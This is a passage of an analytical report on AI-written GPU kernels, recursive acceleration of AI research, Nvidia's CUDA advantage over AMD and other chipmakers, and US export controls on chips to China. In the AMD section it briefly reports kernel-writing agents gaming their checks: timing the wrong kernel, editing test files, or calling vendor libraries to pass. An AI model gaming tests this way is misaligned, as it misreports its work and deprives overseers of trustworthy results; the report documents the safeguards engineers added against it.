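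Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic's coding, experiment design and synthetic data depend on inference compute, which every leading developer has expanded enormously. On this view, some of the gains that seem to come from better AI researchers come from running many more of them, and the company's budget limits how many it can run. Ball calls this weak recursion, like using iron tools to make more iron. He sees almost no evidence for strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its own successor.

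Both Ball's account and METR's could be right. If inference compute drives much of the acceleration, serving kernels matter more to AI research than one would expect from their effect on users, because faster kernels let the same budget run more AI researchers.

#### From faster progress to the loop gain

Doubling the overall pace of capability progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works backwards from METR's result. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributes. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. That speedup has to grow over time because the easy ideas run out sooner, so she suggests about 10x.

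That is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff estimated for themselves in October, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers those polls very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and faster individual work doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. The match between the two estimates also depends on Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, which nobody has measured. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

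Even if METR's result is correct, it doesn't mean the loop gain has reached 1. Outside inputs such as staff and chips are still growing, and a loop with a gain of 0.6 to 0.67 would eventually make algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as those inputs would alone. That gain is near the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. With a loop gain of 1 or more, the pace of improvement would keep rising even if those inputs stopped growing. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x as newer models entered the data might be an early sign of this, but the uncertainty is much larger than the difference.

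Other readers take the trend more seriously. Cotra argues that if each improved model speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report similarly but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation holds only if the loop gain stays high after AI has exhausted the easily checked tasks, and one year of data from one company can't establish that.

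#### How much of this kernels could explain

METR's public findings don't single out kernels, but their possible contribution is easy to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 4x to 5x annual growth in training compute and 3x annual algorithmic progress, so effective compute was growing about 13.5x a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress that is 1.9 times as fast corresponds to growth of about 140x a year, which requires an additional factor of about 10 every year.

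If automated kernel work made all of a developer's training 1.25 times as fast within one year, matching the gain OpenAI reported for serving, it would supply about 10% of the additional factor on a logarithmic scale. Later rounds at a loop gain of 0.56 would raise that to about 22% if they all took place within the year. The 1% gain Google measured in Gemini's training would supply less than half a percent.

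## Nvidia's software advantage and export controls

Better kernels let a developer get more work out of the chips it already owns. They could also make it easier to switch to another chipmaker, because software is a large part of why AI companies stay with Nvidia. This ease of switching also matters for American export controls, since limits on Nvidia's chips have more effect when the alternatives are hard to use.

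### What the CUDA moat consists of

Engineers and investors call Nvidia's software advantage the CUDA moat. CUDA is nearly twenty years old. AMD's equivalent is ROCm, with a programming layer called HIP, and CUDA code needs converting before it will run there. Several things keep customers with Nvidia:

- code they have already written in CUDA
- libraries of tuned kernels, such as cuBLAS
- compilers, profilers and debuggers
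- engineers who know the hardware
- serving software that works across many chips, and the machines and automated tests that keep it working

Language models are most clearly useful for converting existing code. According to AMD, its conventional conversion tool, HIPify, preserved up to 81% of the CUDA code in one internal test. The rest takes an engineer's time, but a language model can write it, compile it and fix whatever fails. Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, said in April 2026 that Claude was better than HIPify. Wccftech reported a Reddit user's claim that Claude Code had ported an entire CUDA backend to ROCm in 30 minutes, though a correct port can still be slow.

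Tuned libraries are harder to replace. Even on Nvidia's own chips, the long automated search by Cursor and Nvidia didn't match cuBLAS overall at matrix multiplication. Models depend on compilers and profilers rather than replacing them, so a chip with poor tools slows down both models and human programmers.

There is better evidence that models can stand in for scarce engineers. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) describe how their firm, SemiAnalysis, uses agents to benchmark new language models on release day. The agents set up the tests, trace errors to the public serving software and often write the fix, with some guidance. Shan and colleagues say that a team of 2.5 engineers could not have done this three to six months earlier, and that agents help AMD offset Nvidia's larger engineering staff.

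How much this matters depends on the size of the customer. Suppose a port takes 30 engineers nine months, at $400,000 a year each. It would cost $9 million, less than 1% of a $1 billion chip order, so a large buyer could afford it. The delay is a bigger problem for that buyer. If a chip stays competitive for 24 months, a nine-month port uses up more than a third of that time. For a company that spends $5 million a year on chips, the $9 million rules out switching, and cheap conversion could make it practical.

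### Model-written kernels on other chips

The published results vary a great deal in how strong a baseline they use:

| Chip | What models wrote | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct, 2025 | 30 Triton kernels | 19 correct, 0.92x on average | Experts' kernels |
| AMD MI355X, 2026 | One matrix kernel | 1.22x for the whole system | Same system without the change |
| Intel B580 | One position-encoding kernel | 7.9x for the kernel, 1.09x for a forward pass | Reference kernel |
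| Apple M4 Max | KernelBench v0.1 programs | 1.22x on average | Ordinary PyTorch |
| Non-Nvidia accelerator at Alibaba | 30 operators | 0.99x on a typical operator, for the best model | Alibaba's production kernels |

#### AMD

Both AMD results come from GEAK, AMD's kernel-writing agent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* recounts the 2025 test, in which the agent was useful but worse than the experts. A second version searches over a population of kernels and uses AMD's profiler. *Xe-Forge* (2026) puts its best speedup at 2.59x, but that figure means little without a baseline. According to Yu and colleagues, GPU Kernel Scientist, a research system from 2025, also evolves kernels for AMD's accelerators.

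The 1.22x gain on the MI355X is more informative because it covers the whole system. Shan and colleagues took it from GEAK's log of verified results. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken at least 18% of the running time, so AMD had been shipping code that slowed the whole system. The log also records a limit of about 1.1x on the grouped matrix multiplications that many recent models use.

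AMD's engineers had to spend much of their effort checking the results. At one point, GEAK timed the original kernel instead of the agent's version, and AMD later added protection against agents that edit the test files. Apex, AMD's environment for training agents, checks for kernels that merely call AMD's tuned libraries.

In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's MI355X in about three days, porting or writing almost all the kernels with "basically no human intervention". Anthropic estimated that such work used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months. It had started working with AMD's GPUs only that year, and has agreed to use up to 2 gigawatts of them.

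Taken literally, the claim means that porting was 60 to 120 times as fast as before. But a footnote limits the three days to prompt processing for one model "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic hasn't said whether the three days also covered the memory-bound work of generating answers. Tom's Hardware points out that it also hasn't said how fast the model ran compared with Nvidia's chips. The claim is decent evidence that models have made it much quicker to get started on a new chip, but it provides little evidence about whether AMD's chips then match Nvidia's.

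#### Intel and Apple

*KernelFoundry* (2026) describes an evolutionary system that wrote the Intel kernel in the table. The kernel applies rotary embedding, the step in a language model that encodes each token's position in the text. Making it 7.9 times as fast cut a forward pass of Llama 3 from 0.413 to 0.38 seconds, which implies that the old kernel took about 9% of the time. Further work on the kernel could not raise the total speedup above 1.10x.

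Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on writing kernels for Metal, Apple's counterpart to CUDA. When OpenAI's o3 was given error messages, the share of its kernels that worked rose from about 60% on the first attempt to 94% on the fifth. The average speedup was 1.87x on the original KernelBench but only about 1.22x on the version with larger inputs. Speedups were measured only against ordinary PyTorch, because PyTorch's compiler did not yet work properly on Metal.

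Gimlet Labs' showcase result is a 4.65x speedup for one network, but the printed program never runs the Metal kernels it contains. It does all the work through ordinary PyTorch operations. If Gimlet Labs timed that version, the speedup is real but came from rearranging the computation, so it isn't evidence that the model could write fast Metal code.

#### Chinese chips

The evidence is thinnest for the chips that matter most to export controls. Yu and colleagues list AscendKernelGen, a language model trained to write kernels in AscendC, the language of Huawei's Ascend chips, but they give no speedups for it. The sparse-attention kernel that takes the most time in DeepSeek-V4 training on Ascend is an obvious target. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels for GPUs from Nvidia and from MetaX, a Chinese chip company, but its best-known scores are for Nvidia's GPUs.

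#### Companies' own accelerators

Zhang and colleagues cite AccelOpt, a 2025 system that improves its own kernels for AI accelerators as it gains experience. Meta has deployed model-written kernels on its in-house MTIA chips as well as on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to Clark's *Import AI 439*.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows that a large developer can leave CUDA altogether, but it isn't evidence about model-written kernels. In August 2026 Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported that Jalapeño had higher peak throughput per kilowatt and lower token latency than the commercial systems it was compared with on InferenceX. The comparison used OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, and Friar says the chip also did well on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. She credits OpenAI's practice of designing the model, software and chip together, and doesn't say who or what wrote the kernels. OpenAI was using GPT-5.6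 to rewrite production kernels by then, so models may well have helped.

### What Nvidia keeps

Nvidia uses the same tools. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said in April that Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels, and that "nobody knows our architecture better than we do". If models make both AMD's and Nvidia's kernels 1.4 times as fast, their relative speed stays the same. AMD gains ground only if its software started further from its hardware's maximum speed than Nvidia's, as it probably did.

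Models are also better at CUDA than at rival languages. The training datasets that Yu and colleagues list consist mostly of CUDA and Triton code. This is probably much of the reason the agents did poorly in Alibaba's test, where they had to write in FlyDSL, a language for AMD's GPUs. The weakness looks fixable, since reference kernels and written advice helped in that test. AMD may even have an advantage here, because it publishes its compiler and most of its kernels, which agents can read.

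Shan and colleagues argue that Nvidia's software advantage has shifted from single kernels to systems of many chips. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through a few of several hundred sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight puts 4 on each GPU instead of 32, which frees memory for users' caches and gives each expert larger batches. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from spreading a related model's experts more widely. This requires kernels, network software and request routing to work together, and in July 2026 AMD's versions still failed in some combinations.

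Some of those failures were silent. One of AMD's low-precision kernels never initialised a buffer, so DeepSeek-R1 produced fluent but wrong text and scored zero on a test of school mathematics problems. AMD fixed this in June, but a month later another fault still cut the score from about 94% to 80% when exactly 64 requests ran together. Tests that check one kernel at a time would probably miss errors like these. Catching them takes a large, stable set of machines that constantly runs whole models.

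According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's developers have less than a tenth of the stable in-house GPU capacity that Nvidia's do, and agents make the shortage worse. An engineer used to need a couple of servers but may now run dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs to test its code on. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, also has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to tune and test kernels for both. Shan and colleagues still give AMD a "great chance of success" if it solves the shortage and its production problems. Where models write the code, the scarce resource may become chips to test it on, which Nvidia makes.

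### The export controls at the end of 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips are going.

In December 2025 President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200, a chip one step up from the H100, for sale to China in return for a 25% fee to the government. In January 2026 Commerce loosened its licensing rules, replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports licence data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Companies sought licences for 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs, and between December and May Commerce approved 879,000 for Chinese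 companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

Few of those chips seem to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

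A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightened the controls elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates join the places that need licences, with some exceptions.
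- Factories that make or package certain advanced chips need a licence to hand them over unless BIS's rules recognise the designer.
- The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on the weights of advanced AI models, is gone.

The limit on rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Chips used only for commercial recommender systems are exempt, but their operators must file a report.

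### Whether better kernels weaken the controls

The case that automated kernel optimization weakens these controls rests on four claims:

1. The controls hurt partly because the chips that Chinese companies can still get lack good software.
2. Models can write that software.
3. Companies under the controls can use such models.
4. Software, rather than the supply of chips and memory, is what limits these companies.

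If any of these is false, the controls keep most of their force.

#### Other chips lack good software

New chips do often start with poor software. Shan and colleagues report that fixes to AMD's software made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times as fast within 30 days, and AMD has far more experience with AI software than most chip companies. Demand for H200s also fits this claim, since Chinese companies sought millions of them even though Huawei sells an alternative.

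But the requests are ambiguous evidence. They included AMD's MI325X, which doesn't run CUDA, and companies may want American chips because they are faster or available in larger numbers. Big Chinese companies have also already written a good deal of software for other chips, such as the production kernels that Alibaba used as its baseline. The software gap is probably wider for smaller firms.

#### Models can write it

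If Anthropic's account is right, models can now get a language model running on an unfamiliar chip and improve some kernels that the chip's maker had neglected. The evidence is weaker that they can match the best kernels on a chip that was rare in their training data, and weaker still that they can write software that coordinates many chips. The published evidence doesn't settle whether models can do this for Huawei's Ascend chips.

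#### Companies under the controls can use the models

The claim that Chinese developers can use capable models is the easiest to accept. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-linked firms, but its researchers had some way to use American models, since they ran their test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others. Chinese developers also publish capable models, such as GLM-5.2, which came fairly close to Claude Opus 4.8 on KernelBench-Mega. The Kernel-Smith team says its 235-billion-parameter model wrote faster kernels on KernelBench than Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

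American models may still be better at designing kernels without an expert's design to follow. On D2K-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored about 2.3 times as high as GLM-5.3 when neither had the experts' design. A Chinese company can avoid that disadvantage on Nvidia's chips by using the experts' published kernels, but there may be none for a Chinese chip, so access to the strongest model matters most there.

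The November rule could restrict that access indirectly. Holland & Knight quotes its preamble, which extends the licence requirement to data centres whose customers train or provide advanced AI models for companies from restricted countries. Read literally, the preamble could affect an American developer that serves its model to a Chinese company from a large foreign data centre.

#### Software is what limits them

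The licence data count against this claim. Companies sought about 2.5 million more chips than Commerce approved. A 1.5x software gain is equivalent to adding half as many chips as a company already has, so the companies would already need the equivalent of about 5 million H200s for that gain to match 2.5 million more. Kernel optimization also can't add memory bandwidth.

Some of the controls are unrelated to the CUDA moat. The November rule limits chip factories and packagers to restrict the supply of advanced chips to designers that BIS doesn't trust, and tuning can't make up for chips that were never made. Supply limits also slow the software work, because agents need chips to test on. Clark also seems to see chips as the constraint. He wrote that only American companies could train frontier models, but that Chinese ones might join them after the relaxation of export controls.

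A good test of the fourth claim would compare Huawei's output, and the memory it can obtain, with the demand for its chips. If Chinese companies had Ascend chips sitting unused because the software was too poor, better kernels would make a lot of computing power available at once. If every chip Huawei can make already has a buyer, better kernels would add computing power only by increasing the chips' utilization.

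### What a 1.5x gain changes

Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 chips and an American rival has 500,000 of the same kind. Raising utilization from 30% to 45% gives 1.5 times as much useful computing from the chips already held. What it does to the rival's lead depends on what the rival does:

| Utilization | Company's useful computing (chips at full speed) | Rival's | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
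| Both at 30% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 5x |
| Only the company reaches 45% | 45,000 | 150,000 | 3.3x |
| Both reach 45% | 45,000 | 225,000 | 5x |
| Rival at 45%, company still at 30% | 30,000 | 225,000 | 7.5x |

When both improve, the lead stays the same as a ratio, but the absolute gap grows from 120,000 chips' worth of work to 180,000. The argument against the controls therefore depends on the company moving from the last row to the third by catching up with software its rival already has. That would cut the lead from 7.5x to 5x, but it can happen only once, and afterward the gap again depends on the number of chips. If the rival also has better kernel-writing models, it may pull ahead a little in utilization too.

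Gains that everyone shares do little harm if the export controls are meant to keep American developers ahead. But if the aim is to keep Chinese companies below some absolute level of capability, a 1.5x gain brings them closer to that level regardless of what rivals do.

The November limit on rented computing is an absolute limit on peak speed. Its 12 million units equal about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 17 months on that much hardware at 30% utilization and 11 months at 45%. Better kernels therefore let a Chinese company do more useful work on rented hardware without anyone needing a licence. BIS could lower the limit to compensate, but it has no practical way to measure renters' utilization.

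The exemption for recommender systems supports the same conclusion. Recommenders, such as Meta's ads models, have shown some of the largest gains from automated kernels, and a Chinese company can rent any number of chips for them. Those gains don't directly help train language models, but they may free up chips in China for that work.

### Policy conclusions

Critics of chip sales to China want tighter limits on the chips themselves. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the approved chips went to companies the Pentagon associates with China's military, and he doubts that Commerce did a serious security review. BIS takes a narrower version of this position. It has extended its controls to rented computing, which it calls a "logical extension" of the existing rules. Neither bases its case on kernel optimization, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,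 addressed efficiency in a January 2025 essay. He argued that developers spend their savings on more capable models, so access to chips matters more as software improves. The third row of the table is a simple version of his argument.

Another option is to restrict access to the models that write kernels. The Biden administration's control on model weights was a step in this direction, though it had a broader purpose, and the Trump administration rescinded it without ever enforcing it. Such a control would have to account for the capable Chinese models that already exist and stop the spread of kernels, which are short text files that anyone can copy. Controls on programming tools, which BIS already applies to software associated with the restricted chips, face a similar problem because AMD's compiler and the main serving systems are public.

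Huang drew the opposite conclusion in 2025, when he called the controls a failure that had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Kernel-writing models strengthen his argument as it applies to software, since they make it cheaper for those companies to do without CUDA. They also weaken a common argument for selling chips to China, that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. If models can move code between chips in days, a developer who buys H200s this year can switch to Huawei's chips as soon as enough are available.
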